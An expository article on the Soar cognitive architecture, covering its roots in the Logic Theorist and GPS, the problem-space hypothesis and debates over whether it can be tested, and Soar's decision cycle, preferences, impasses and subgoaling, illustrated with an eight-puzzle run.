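# Soar, the problem-space hypothesis and the fate of general agents built on search

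## What is a problem space, and how did search become a theory of intelligence?

Soar is a computer system that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began building at Carnegie Mellon University in 1982, as a step towards general intelligence. They wanted one program that could work on any task a mind can take on, from the routine to the very hard, and learn from all of them. In *SOAR*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) traced its ancestry to a 1956 program for proving theorems in logic. Throughout that line of work, researchers treated pursuing a goal as searching for a way to reach it. An agent tries out actions, in the world or in imagination, until some sequence of them achieves the goal. Newell and his colleagues believed this was true of people as well as machines, and their approach dominated the psychology of problem solving until the mid-1990s.

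### States, operators and the eight puzzle

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a toy problem. The eight puzzle is a three-by-three tray with eight numbered tiles and one blank cell, and the player slides tiles into the blank until the numbers form a required pattern. Here is the example that Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird used, with the blank shown as a dash:

```
start        goal
2 8 3        1 2 3
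1 6 4        8 - 4
7 - 5        7 6 5
```

Each arrangement of the tiles is a *state*. An *operator* is an action, real or imagined, that turns one state into another. In this puzzle, the only kind of operator is sliding a neighbouring tile into the blank. A *goal test* checks whether a state is a desired one, here by comparing the board with the target cell by cell. In chess, many positions are checkmate, so the test has to be a general procedure rather than a comparison with one board. The states and operators together make up a *problem space*, and solving the problem means getting from the initial state to a desired one by applying operators. Nobody has to list the states beforehand, because operators create new states as they are applied.

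From the start shown above, there are three possible moves, sliding the 6 down, the 7 right or the 5 left. The shortest solution takes five moves (6 down, 8 down, 2 right, 1 up, 8 left), but a program that cannot tell a good move from a bad one has to try them all. Three choices at each of ten steps give 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 paths, and twenty steps give about 3.5 billion. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, Newell and Simon (1976) gave the general rule that if every state leads to B new ones, a tree of depth D grows as B<sup>D</sup>. Unlike most problems worth solving, the eight puzzle is small enough to search completely. Its nine cells allow only 362,880 arrangements, half of them reachable from any given start, and a modern computer can check those in a moment.

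The remedy is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb about which operator looks promising. *Heuristic search* uses such rules to choose operators step by step instead of examining every possibility. A simple heuristic for the eight puzzle scores a move +1 if it brings a tile into its goal cell, −1 if it takes a tile out of its goal cell, and 0 otherwise. At the start, moving the 6 down scores +1 and the other two moves score −1. At the second step, moving the 8 and moving the 1 both score 0, so the heuristic doesn't settle the choice, although only moving the 8 is part of the five-move solution. In general, heuristics cut the search down a great deal, but they sometimes don't distinguish between moves and sometimes favor the wrong one.

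### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Newell arrived at these ideas with Herbert Simon, who was then studying decision making in organisations, and Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California. Their first working program was the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. Its states were logical expressions, and its operators made new expressions from old ones. Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a survey of Newell's research, dates the program's first proof to 9 August 1956.

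*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reported how the Logic Theorist performed on the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. The program was given the theorems in the book's order and could reuse each one it had proved. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. The best exhaustive method that Newell, Shaw and Simon had devised would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The comparison somewhat favors the program, since its creators also devised the method it was compared with. Still, it showed that selective search could succeed where one plausible form of brute force was hopeless.

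A follow-up experiment is at least as interesting, given Soar's later use of learning. With the earlier theorems in memory, the program had proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. It found no proof after the experimenters erased those theorems, but when they restored just one, Theorem 2.03, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Stored results could therefore replace a great deal of search, provided they were the right ones.

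The Logic Theorist's methods were all specific to logic. The General Problem Solver, or GPS, which the three men began in 1957, attempted to separate the machinery of problem solving from the description of any particular task. Its central technique, which Newell and Simon named *means-ends analysis*, came from psychology. The two had asked people to think aloud while working on logic problems, and Simon (1997) recalled in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, that they extracted the technique from the record of a single subject. The problem solver compares the current state with the goal, finds a difference between them, picks an operator known to reduce differences of that kind, and applies it. Then it starts again from the new state.

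Laird and Rosenbloom illustrated the procedure with a journey. A traveller at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh wants to be at an office in Menlo Park, California. The most important difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that best reduces it is a commercial flight. The traveller can't take the flight yet, being neither at the airport nor in possession of a ticket. GPS would treat each obstacle as a new problem and attack it in the same way. The airport is a few miles across the city, so a cab reduces that difference, and buying a ticket removes the other obstacle. The traveller can then fly to California, where one more round of the procedure covers the short distance to the office. The procedure isn't guaranteed to succeed, because it can pick an operator that reduces the current difference but makes a later one worse.

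GPS used this one method to solve a variety of problems, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. It could not solve real-world problems, because their search trees grew too fast. It also depended heavily on its programmers, who had to supply each new domain's representation of states, its operators, and information about which operators reduce which differences. Simon noted that later work let GPS build some of its operators from simpler ones and learn which differences they reduce, but a person still had to provide the initial formulation. In the travel example, that person has already chosen to represent location, money and tickets, and to leave out irrelevant details such as the traveller's shoes.

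A puzzle that Newell and Simon studied at length shows how much this choice matters. The solver must replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum. One can search through assignments of digits to letters, but the search becomes easier if the states also record the carries between columns and whether each letter stands for an odd or an even number. Much of the intelligence in such a solution lies in setting up the space, which GPS could not do for itself.

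### Production rules and cognitive architectures

GPS also had a fault in its control structure. It tended to get stuck deep in subgoals within subgoals, and the top levels of the program had no way to regain control. Newell and Simon's human subjects behaved more flexibly. Many of their decisions looked like separate pieces of knowledge, each used when the situation called for it.

In the 1960s this led Newell and Simon to *production rules*, a notation that already existed in logic and programming. A production rule has a condition and an action. It fires when its condition matches the contents of *working memory*, a short-term store that holds the current goals, states and operators. The action then changes those contents, which may allow other rules to match. No rule calls another by name. Newell compared the arrangement to a group of workers watching one blackboard, each ready to add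 something when he sees the need.

The Soar version of the eight puzzle includes a rule that reads roughly as follows in plain English:

> If the task is the eight puzzle, and a move would put back the tile that has just moved, then rate that move as the worst choice.

Suppose the 6 has just slid down. Working memory then holds the new board, a note of the last move, and four candidate moves, one of which slides the 6 back up. The rule matches that candidate and adds a low rating for it. The rule does not choose a move, and it does not depend on what other rules have contributed. A programmer can therefore add a second rule, such as one favouring moves that bring a tile home, without rewriting the first. This made production rules attractive to anyone who hoped to build systems with a lot of knowledge. It also left open what should happen when matching rules conflict. PSG, an early system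 of Newell's, fired the first matching rule on its list.

Such questions concern what Newell came to call a *cognitive architecture*, the fixed machinery of a mind or agent. It consists of the agent's memories, decision procedure and way of learning, as distinct from the knowledge the agent holds. Newell likened this distinction to the one between hardware and software. The rule about putting tiles back is knowledge, which one could delete or replace with a rule about chess. The process that compares rules with working memory and chooses a move is architecture, and it stays the same whatever the task. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes the designer's challenge as providing enough structure for coherent, purposeful behaviour while leaving the agent free to adapt to each task and environment.

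### Weak methods and the heuristic search hypothesis

Means-ends analysis belongs to a family that Newell named the *weak methods*, general search techniques that need little knowledge of the task. The simplest, generate and test, produces candidate solutions one after another and checks each. Depth-first search follows one line of moves as far as it will go before backing up to try another. Hill climbing makes whichever move improves a score, such as the +1, 0, −1 score above, and can get stuck on a state from which every move lowers the score. Means-ends analysis needs slightly more knowledge of the task, because it depends on information about which operators reduce which differences.

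The methods are weak because they limit the explosive growth of the search tree but don't prevent it. Newell and Simon contrasted them with the techniques for linear programming, a class of optimisation problems whose structure lets a solver compute the answer without branching. Where no comparable theory is known, only the weak methods remain. They appeared so regularly in AI programs that Laird and Newell (1983), in *A Universal Weak Method*, suggested that they may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems.

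Newell and Simon had made the general claim behind this in their lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. They used the term *physical symbol systems* for physical devices, including brains, that store and manipulate symbols. Their *heuristic search hypothesis* is that such a system "exercises its intelligence in problem solving by search". It searches by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one is a solution.

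Newell and Simon argue that having a problem requires a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Having the test does not supply a good generator. Anyone can recognise checkmate, for example, but nobody has a procedure that directly generates a winning strategy in chess. Since time and computing power are limited, the solver has to produce candidates in some order, and its success depends on that order. Newell and Simon concluded that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

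They offered this as an empirical generalisation and acknowledged the limits of the evidence. Few programs of the time worked at a professional level; the exceptions they named were Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, a program for chemical analysis. In chess and some kinds of theorem proving, programs had reached the standard of a competent amateur, and in tasks that involved seeing, hearing or moving about, they were far behind people. Twenty years of programs had shown that heuristic search can produce some intelligent behaviour, but they could not establish the much larger claim that all intelligence in problem solving comes from it.

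Some of the lecture's material points to a source of skill other than search. Chess programs of the day could examine a million branches before a move, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attributed much of the difference to recognition, since a master has stored about 50,000 patterns and seeing one of them suggests what to do. They also discussed a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, and asked whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every layout would take a very long time, but the two missing squares have the same colour and each domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no. Newell and Simon suggested that the solver might still be searching, through representations of the problem instead of layouts, and admitted that this was "largely unexplored territory".

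Newell and Simon answered the worry about recognition by arguing that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a competent solver subtracts CX from both sides, subtracts B, and divides by A − C, without a wrong turn. They still counted this as search, through a tree with a branching factor of one. On that reading, more knowledge narrows the tree but never eliminates it. Newell later extended the same reasoning to routine behaviour.

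## What does the problem-space hypothesis claim, and can it be tested?

In a 1980 chapter, *Reasoning, Problem Solving, and Decision Processes*, Newell proposed that people organise all their goal-directed symbolic activity in problem spaces. He called this the *problem-space hypothesis*. The heuristic search hypothesis of the Turing lecture had been about solving problems, but this one also covered activity people wouldn't ordinarily call problem solving, such as doing a routine sum. Newell and colleagues later extended the hypothesis from people to any general intelligence and built Soar around it.

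The words "goal-directed" and "symbolic" limit the hypothesis. They exclude reflexes, which aren't directed at a goal in the relevant sense, and the early stages of seeing, which aren't symbolic. Everything Soar does deliberately is a step in a search, but it also does several things automatically, including creating goals, ending them and learning. These belong to the fixed architecture, so they aren't steps in any search.

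### Routine behaviour as search without alternatives

AI programmers of the 1980s commonly used a problem space for the hard part of a task and ordinary code for the rest. An eight-puzzle program might use search to choose a move and a few lines of Lisp code to carry it out. Newell thought that the hard and routine parts differ only in how much the agent knows. *Search control* is knowledge about which operator to try next. When this knowledge is complete, the agent picks the right operator at every step and appears to be following a procedure.

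*A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture as a basis for general intelligence* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) used written subtraction to illustrate how Soar works. In 53 − 37, the states are the stages of the calculation, and the operators include borrowing ten from the next column, subtracting within a column and moving left. Someone who knows the method borrows, takes 7 from 13, moves left and takes 3 from 4 to get 16. Only one operator comes to mind at each step. A child who has forgotten about borrowing may take the 3 from the 7 instead and get 24. If she checks by adding 24 to 37, she gets 61, realizes she has made a mistake and tries another way. She is now searching, but with the same states and mostly the same operators as the person who knew the method.

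In Newell's view, an agent uses the same machinery for routine tasks as it does when its knowledge runs out. A conventional subtraction program with the borrowing instruction missing would stop or print a wrong answer. An agent organised in problem spaces can treat the gap as a choice it still has to make, and Soar does so by setting up a subgoal. Likewise, if an operator such as factoring a polynomial is too complex for a few rules to perform directly, Soar performs it by working in another problem space.

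### The trade between knowledge and search

If routine and difficult tasks lie on one scale, an agent should be able to move along it by learning. Newell developed this idea in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), based on his William James Lectures at Harvard. An agent can prepare by storing knowledge for immediate retrieval, or deliberate by working through possibilities when the task arrives. He pictured a graph with stored knowledge on one axis and the amount of search on the other. Each curve on the graph connects combinations that give the same level of performance, so an agent can trade knowledge for search, or the reverse, and perform equally well.

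Suppose a task takes six steps with three options at each, only one sequence of choices succeeds, and a mistake shows up only at the end. An agent with no search control may have to try 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 sequences. A rule that identifies the correct option at one step divides that number by three.

| Steps settled by rules | Sequences left to try |
|---|---|
| 0 | 729 |
| 1 | 243 |
| 2 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 |
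| 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 |

An agent that has no rules but tries 729 sequences a second is certain to finish within a second, and so is one that has rules for three steps and tries only 27 a second. Someone who saw only their results could not tell them apart. An agent with rules for all six steps would need to try only one sequence a second to match them, and its behaviour would be routine.

Rules save more search as the task gets longer. With twelve steps, the agent without rules faces 531,441 sequences, while complete search control takes only six more rules. Knowledge looks this useful partly because the example assumes that the rules are always right and take no time to consult. Newell did not make the second assumption. He distinguished *problem search*, in which the agent tries operators, from *knowledge search*, in which it looks through its own memory for whatever bears on the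 situation, and knowledge search also takes time.

The trade-off between knowledge and search also appears in a realistic task: adding ten search-control rules to a Soar program for configuring computers cut the number of decisions from 1,731 to 150. Chess shows the trade-off less clearly. The programs of the 1970s searched far more than grandmasters did and still played worse, so the extra search had not yet made up for the missing knowledge.

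*The Knowledge Level*, Newell's (1981) presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, separated what an agent knows from the data structures that hold it. It tied knowledge to a principle of rationality, under which an agent that knows an action will lead to its goal takes that action. By that standard, an ideal agent given the rules of the eight puzzle would need no search, since the rules already imply the solution. Real agents can't draw out all the implications of their stored knowledge, and search is one way of drawing out some of them. The trade-off is therefore between search and the knowledge an agent can bring to mind immediately.

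The trade also assumes a fixed problem space. When the task is to cover a checkerboard missing two corners with dominoes, a better rule for placing them helps far less than switching to counting the colours of the squares. In the same address, Newell conceded that nobody had found a reasonable way to formulate the search for a good representation so that an AI system could tackle it. If his hypothesis is right, this search must also have states and operators. Seven years later, creating new representations was still on the list of things Soar could not do, which left a considerable gap in the support for a claim about all goal-directed activity.

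### Eleven hypotheses about general intelligence

The problem-space hypothesis is one of eleven hypotheses that Newell and colleagues used to summarize Soar's design in 1987. The list uses two of Soar's own terms. An *impasse* occurs when Soar's knowledge does not determine what to do next, and *chunking* is how Soar learns, by storing the result of each subgoal as a new rule.

| Hypothesis | Content | Standing in AI in 1987 |
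|---|---|---|
| Physical symbol system | A general intelligence has to be a symbolic system | Almost universal |
| Goal structure | A symbolic system of goals keeps control of behaviour | Almost universal |
| Uniform elementary representation | All declarative knowledge has one elementary form | Familiar, rarely taken so far |
| Problem space | Problem spaces are the basic unit of all goal-directed behaviour | Familiar, rarely taken so far |
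| Production system | Production rules are the right form for all long-term knowledge | Familiar, rarely taken so far |
| Universal subgoaling | Any decision can become a goal in its own right | Familiar, rarely taken so far |
| Automatic subgoaling | All goals arise from impasses, and the architecture creates them | Familiar, rarely taken so far |
| Control knowledge | Any amount of knowledge, general or specific, can bear on any decision | Familiar, rarely taken so far |
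| Weak method | The weak methods are the basic methods of intelligence | Familiar, rarely taken so far |
| Weak-method emergence | Weak methods arise directly from knowledge of the task | Unique to Soar |
| Uniform learning | Chunking is the general learning mechanism | Familiar, rarely taken so far |

The right-hand column gives the judgement of Soar's designers. They did not grade the hypotheses in the large middle group individually, and elsewhere in the same paper they called automatic subgoaling the architecture's most novel feature. For most of the list, Soar differed from other systems in how far it took each hypothesis. For example, many other systems kept all their long-term knowledge in production rules but didn't learn.

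The exception is weak-method emergence, in which general search methods arise from knowledge about the task. Earlier programs contained separate procedures for hill climbing, means-ends analysis and other methods, with some way of choosing among them. Soar had no such procedures. Given knowledge of how to evaluate a task's states, and a preference for operators that led to better-valued states, it performed hill climbing. With different knowledge, it followed a different method.

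Even Soar's competitors accepted a more modest version of the problem-space hypothesis. John Anderson, whose ACT architecture was Soar's main rival as a model of the mind, sketched what he called the canonical conception of problem solving. Anderson (1993) traced it to Newell and Simon and treated the problem-solving state as probably its most basic term. The disputed part of Newell's hypothesis is its claim to cover all human goal-oriented symbolic activity.

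### The charge of emptiness

Psychologists eventually complained that this way of thinking explained too little because it ruled out nothing. Burns and Vollmeyer (2000), in *Problem Solving*, observed that introductory textbooks presented competing theories of perception, attention and memory, while their chapters on problem solving resembled one another and contained no theories. They valued search as a language for describing what people do, but objected that it "makes no testable predictions, so there can be no competing theory".

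The objection was made against Newell and Simon's 1972 account of problem solving, but the 1980 hypothesis is more exposed to it, since both search and the absence of search count in its favour. For example, someone baking from a recipe can be described as searching a problem space with a branching factor of one, where each stage of the batter is a state, each instruction is an operator and the recipe is complete search control. A washing machine running its programme can be described the same way. If any orderly sequence of steps can be redescribed like this, a successful redescription is no evidence about how the baker's mind works.

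Some of the early evidence for Soar is weak because a production system can in principle carry out any computation. By 1987 Soar's designers had run it on several small routine tasks, including elementary syllogisms and finding a root of a quadratic equation, but there was never much doubt that someone could get these tasks to run in Soar. The demonstrations showed that a problem space is a workable format for routine tasks, which is much less than Newell had claimed.

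A defender can answer that the hypothesis concerns how an agent is built, not whether an outsider can describe it in a certain way. A baker who runs out of eggs can consider oil or yoghurt instead, whereas a washing machine has no representation of alternatives, so when a step fails it can only stop or carry on regardless. Newell's hypothesis implies that a general intelligence represents its states and operators even during routine work, and that it uses one decision process for both easy and hard cases. Many programs do not work this way, including the mixtures of search and ordinary code that most AI researchers were writing. The hypothesis is therefore a substantive claim about architecture, and one can determine whether it holds for a machine by examining the design.

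It is harder to test whether general intelligence *requires* this organisation. A generally intelligent system organised differently would refute the claim, but in 1987 people were the only known example of general intelligence, and how people are organised was part of the dispute. The Soar project instead tried to see how much its existing mechanisms could do. Rosenbloom and colleagues explained that when they wanted a new ability, they first looked for a way to provide it with those mechanisms, and considered a new mechanism only if there was no appropriate way. The 1987 paper listed several abilities that might force a change, including deliberate planning, the acquisition of new tasks and recovery from faulty learning, but said that most of these would probably fit without major extension. This approach exposes the hypothesis to some risk of failure, but not much, because nobody had fixed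 in advance how contrived a solution could be before it counted as a failure.

The best-known evidence from learning is the *power law of practice*, T = aN<sup>−b</sup>, in which the time T a person takes over a task falls as a power of the number of times N she has done it. With an exponent of 0.5, someone who needs 40 seconds on the first attempt needs 20 on the fourth, 10 on the sixteenth and 5 on the sixty-fourth. This curve is consistent with the idea that stored results gradually replace search. But according to Rosenbloom and colleagues, researchers used the law to build a model of human practice and later turned that model into a general learning mechanism for machines. Because the law helped shape the theory, agreement with it is a poor test of the theory. A stricter test would check whether practice on one task speeds up a different task in the way we would expect from their shared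 subgoals.

Predictions about human timing are bolder. Rosenbloom and colleagues estimated that accessing a symbol takes about 10 milliseconds, making an elementary deliberate choice about 100 milliseconds, carrying out a simple sequence of operators about one second, and attaining a goal about ten seconds. This scheme would be hard to reconcile with a person who reliably made fifty separate deliberate choices in a second. But the figures are precise only to the nearest power of ten, and they are an addition to the problem-space hypothesis, so one could change all of them and keep the hypothesis.

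The same looseness affects most psychological tests of Soar. For example, Polk, Newell and Lewis built a Soar theory of how people reason about short verbal problems. Their first assumption was that behaviour always takes place in some problem space, and they made others about memory, decisions and subgoals. If such a model predicts the wrong errors, the cause may be any of these assumptions, or a detail of the program that was not intended as a psychological claim. Soar's designers admitted in 1987 that AI did not yet know which features of an architecture to postulate independently.

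Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, pressed this point about irrelevant detail. They found Soar ill specified as a psychological theory and concluded that it did not hold up under close empirical scrutiny. This conclusion is in some tension with the charge of emptiness, since a theory that predicts nothing cannot fail a test. The two criticisms are compatible if they apply at different levels. A wrong prediction from a particular Soar model does not refute the general claim about problem spaces, because a modeller can always try another space or other search control.

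Newell answered critics who wanted a single decisive test by appealing to the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists reasonably protect the core of a research programme while they revise the assumptions around it. Lakatos thought they should judge the programme by its growth, and in particular by whether its successive versions lead to new discoveries. The reply has merit, but anyone who makes it has to show such growth. *Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programs*, a study of how Soar and a version of ACT developed, objects that Newell never showed this for Soar. In *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, Cooper (2007) judged that Soar's development had followed Lakatos's principles only loosely. He nevertheless defended the general strategy, arguing that an architecture that can't be directly falsified can still develop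 scientifically if its developers adopt broadly Lakatosian standards.

Newell's defence therefore works better for designing machines than for human psychology. An engineer can use the problem-space hypothesis to decide what to build and what to leave out. Psychologists can use it to build models, but a failed prediction would almost always count against the model rather than the hypothesis.

### Searching several spaces at once

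Some psychologists tried to make the idea more testable by specifying which spaces people search. Burns and Vollmeyer trace this work to Herbert Simon and Glenn Lea, who in 1974 distinguished an *instance space*, containing the possible states of a task, from a *rule space*, containing possible rules about it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player who only wants to move one particular stack of discs to another peg can stay in instance space. A player who wants a method for any stack has to search rule space as well, for rules such as that the first move depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even. She tests a rule by making moves and may revise it based on the results. David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar applied the same scheme to science in 1988, with hypotheses in one space and experiments in the other.

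This version does suggest experiments. Vollmeyer, Burns and Keith Holyoak (1996) asked people to learn to control a simulated biology laboratory by changing its inputs and watching its outputs. They told some participants the target state before exploration began and the others only afterwards. Those who knew the target explored as if looking for a path to it, while the others seemed to test rules. The participants who knew the target early learned less about how the system worked and did worse when later given a new target. A theory with two spaces explains this result, because the early goal keeps people in instance space, but a single search for a path does not readily explain it.

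Burns and Vollmeyer added a third level, *model space*, which holds a person's general understanding of the kind of task she faces. They illustrated the levels with a system that has two inputs and one output. A model might be that the inputs' effects add, so that Y = c<sub>0</sub> + c<sub>1</sub>X<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>X<sub>2</sub>, with the constants left open. A rule fills in the constants, for instance Y = 2X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub>. An instance tests the rule. For example, setting both inputs to 5 should give 15. If rules keep failing, the person may drop the assumption that the effects add, which is a move in model space.

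Expert behaviour gives this some support. VanLehn's *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (1988) distinguished searching with little knowledge of the task from using a schema, a stored pattern that links a type of problem to a way of solving it. Applying the right schema involves little search, but finding it can involve some. Burns and Vollmeyer cite a study by Jill Larkin in which two of five expert physicists immediately chose the correct schema for a difficult problem, while the other three tried two or more schemas. Burns and Vollmeyer conceded that psychologists knew least about model space, and that their own proposal needed more development before it was more than a framework. Christian Schunn and Klahr proposed four spaces for scientific discovery.

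Soar can accommodate all of these proposals, because it sets up a new problem space whenever it needs one. Newell suggested in 1989 that it could model Klahr and Dunbar's theory. Burns and Vollmeyer agreed and said the same of every theory with several spaces, but they denied that this made Soar equivalent to such theories. Each theory specifies which spaces there are and how the search in one affects the search in another, and a modeller would have to build those assumptions into Soar. An experiment that favoured three spaces over two would therefore count against one of the theories without affecting the problem-space hypothesis.

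## How does Soar decide what to do, and what happens when it cannot?

Once Soar has started on a task, it opens another problem space only when it fails to make a decision. The version Newell and colleagues described in 1987 made each decision in two stages. First, its rules added everything they could to working memory. Then a fixed procedure read the result and either made one choice or set up a subgoal.

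### The decision cycle

Soar keeps a record in working memory for each goal it is pursuing, with slots for the goal, the problem space, the current state and the current operator. Any of the last three can be empty. Each deliberate step puts something new into one of them, so choosing a problem space, returning to an earlier state and choosing an operator are all the same kind of step.

The cycle begins with the *elaboration phase*, in which all the rules whose conditions match working memory fire at once. What they add may allow other rules to match, and these fire in a second wave, and so on until no rule has anything left to add. Rules can add items to working memory but can't change or delete any, so rules that fire together can't undo each other's work. The phase usually takes fewer than ten waves, and Soar stops it if it reaches a preset limit. In the program for configuring computers,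 a decision typically took about eight rule firings in two waves.

The *decision procedure* then works down from the oldest goal to the newest, checking the problem space, state and operator of each in that order. At the first of these slots where the preferences in working memory require a change, it makes the change, empties the slots below it, and starts a new cycle.

Newell and colleagues traced the opening of an eight-puzzle run. In the first cycle, a rule matches the name of the task and proposes the eight-puzzle problem space, which the decision procedure selects. Rules then describe the starting and desired boards, and the starting board becomes the current state. In the third cycle, one rule fires three times to create the three legal moves, and another rates sliding the 6 down as best because that puts the tile where it belongs. The procedure selects this move. A rule creates a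 new board with the 6 and the blank swapped, another fires seven times to copy the other tiles, and the new board becomes the current state. In the fifth cycle there are four legal moves. A rule rates sliding the 6 back up as worst, but no rule distinguishes between the other three, so the procedure cannot choose a move.

### How preferences combine

Soar had seven kinds of preference in 1987.

| Preference | Meaning |
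|---|---|
| Acceptable | The option is a candidate |
| Reject | Soar must not choose the option |
| Best | The option is as good as any can be |
| Better | The option is better than another named option |
| Indifferent | The option is as good as another named option, or as all others with this mark |
| Worse | The option is worse than another named option |
| Worst | The option is as bad as any can be |

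The procedure first collects the candidates, meaning the options that some preference makes acceptable and none rejects. It then discards every candidate that another one *dominates*. Write x > y for "x is better than y". Option x dominates option y if x > y holds and y > x does not. If C is the set of candidates, the survivors are

M = {x in C : no y in C dominates x}.

If M contains a single option, the procedure selects it. If M contains several options, all mutually indifferent, the procedure keeps the current choice if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random.

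These definitions allow for rules that fire independently. One rule may accept a move that another rejects, so rejection has to override acceptance. A single rule can therefore veto a move however many others favour it. If two rules rank the same pair of moves in opposite orders, neither move dominates the other.

The definitions also allow for gaps in Soar's knowledge. An option is not a candidate unless a rule has made it acceptable, and two options count as indifferent only if the preferences imply it. Soar chooses at random between indifferent options, as a person might toss a coin between two routes known to be equally good. If it lacks the information to compare the options, it reaches an impasse, much as a person who knows nothing about either route has a reason to look at a map.

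### The four kinds of impasse

A *tie* occurs when several options remain and no preference ranks them or marks them as indifferent. The three eight-puzzle moves in the fifth cycle above are an example.

A *conflict* occurs when preferences contradict one another. Suppose a Soar program is planning a drive. One rule ranks the motorway above the back road because it is faster, and another ranks the back road above the motorway because it has no toll. Soar's decision procedure cannot weigh these two reasons against each other.

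A *no-change* impasse occurs when every slot keeps its current value, often because Soar has selected an operator that no rule can carry out. In a later version of the computer-configuration program, rules could directly perform 26 of the 34 operators, but the other eight were too complex. When Soar selected one of these, such as configuring a box, nothing changed, and it had to work out the details in a separate problem space with smaller operators, such as moving on to the next cabinet.

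A *rejection* impasse occurs when a rule rejects the current choice and there is nothing to replace it. For example, the driving program might choose a bridge, learn that it is closed, and have no other acceptable way across the river. This typically happens after Soar has tried all the alternatives and none has worked.

Soar came with 52 general rules that provided default responses when it had no task-specific knowledge. For a tie or a conflict, they proposed a *selection space*, a problem space for comparing the options. When every option had been rejected, they rejected the choice one level up. If no operator would do, for example, they rejected the current state, and another rule then made the previous state acceptable again, so that Soar backed up. If a selected operator had no effect, possibly because it did not apply to the current state, the default was to look for a state where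 it did. GPS did much the same with its traveller, getting him to the airport before trying to put him on the plane.

Task-specific rules could override any of these defaults. Newell and colleagues had little experience with conflicts and little confidence in their way of handling them. The defaults were still essential, because without them or other knowledge of the task, Soar could fall into an endless series of impasses.

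### Why every goal comes from an impasse

At an impasse, the rules have already added everything they can, so running them again can't resolve it. The architecture creates a subgoal with its own record and empty slots. It also notes the kind of impasse, the slot where it arose and the options involved. These notes define the subgoal, which is to find whatever lets the stalled decision proceed. Soar then selects a problem space for the subgoal and searches it, using the same decision procedure as before.

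Any of Soar's decisions can stall, and Soar can set up a subgoal to resolve any that does. Newell and colleagues called this property *universal subgoaling*. The subgoal might be to choose a move, to work out how to perform one, to judge the resulting position, or to make an illegal move legal. Decisions within a subgoal can stall too, which leads to further subgoals. Soar can therefore reason about its own problem solving, and about that reasoning in turn, with no fixed limit on depth.

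*Automatic subgoaling* is the stronger claim that every goal, apart from the task Soar starts with, comes from an impasse. This was true of the 1987 system, where rules could not create goals because preferences could refer to problem spaces, states and operators but not to goals. Soar's four types of impasse were enough to generate every type of subgoal, whereas GPS generated subgoals through means-ends analysis, and a programmer who wanted a different kind had to provide a different method.

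A weakness of this arrangement is that impasses reveal only missing or contradictory knowledge. If a rule clearly favours a bad move, no impasse occurs and Soar makes the move without further deliberation.

A subgoal lasts only as long as the impasse that caused it. The decision procedure starts from the oldest goal in every cycle, so as soon as a new preference settles a decision at a higher level, Soar makes that decision and all the subgoals below it disappear. If two moves are tied and Soar rejects one while evaluating it, Soar selects the other at once without finishing the comparison. The top levels therefore never lose control, which could happen in GPS.

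Few AI systems of the time monitored all their goals continuously, because doing so took a lot of computation. Soar could do it with little extra computation because its architecture created every goal and already checked all the slots in each cycle.

When a subgoal ends, Soar deletes its local data. In the eight puzzle, these include imagined boards and half-finished comparisons, which are useless once Soar has chosen a move. The clean-up is simple because a subgoal's record points to the goal above, but the goal above does not point back. Once the subgoal ends, nothing that remains leads to its record, and Soar deletes whatever it can no longer reach, much as many programming languages reclaim unused memory. It keeps only the results, which are the items connected to a surviving goal, such as the preference that broke the tie. Chunking also stores these results as a rule for later use.

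Soar's architecture detects only that a goal has ended, not whether it succeeded or failed. A subgoal for carrying out an operator ends when Soar produces the new state or rejects the operator.

### The eight puzzle, decision by decision

Suppose Soar no longer has the rule that favours bringing a tile home. It still has the rule against undoing the last move, and it can score the result of a move with the +1, 0, −1 heuristic. The boards are the same as before:

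```
start        goal
2 8 3        1 2 3
1 6 4        8 - 4
7 - 5        7 6 5
```

The first two decisions select the problem space and the starting board. The run then continues as follows, with each level of indentation marking a deeper subgoal.

```
 3  tie between 6 down, 5 left and 7 right
 4      select the selection space
 5      select its initial state
 6      select the operator "evaluate 6 down"
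 7      no change, since no rule can carry this out
 8          select the eight-puzzle space
 9          select the starting board
10          select 6 down
11          select the resulting board, which scores +1
12      select the operator "evaluate 5 left"
```

The selection space has only one operator, which evaluates an option, and Soar creates a version of it for each of the three tied moves. These versions would also tie, as would the operators for comparing them, and so on without end. To prevent this, a default rule marks the versions as indifferent, so Soar begins with any of them.

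No rule can evaluate 6 down directly, so Soar reaches another impasse at the seventh decision. Its default response is *look-ahead*, in which it recreates the original situation inside the subgoal and tries the move there, without changing the actual puzzle. At the eleventh decision the 6 is in its goal cell on the imagined board, and a rule gives the move a score of +1. The score is connected to the selection space, so it survives when the look-ahead subgoal and its imagined board disappear.

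Soar evaluates the other two moves in the same way. Moving the 5 or the 7 takes a tile out of its goal cell, so each scores −1. Rules then turn the scores into preferences that rank moving the 6 above the other two moves and mark those two as indifferent. These preferences break the tie, so Soar removes the selection subgoal and moves the 6 down on the actual board.

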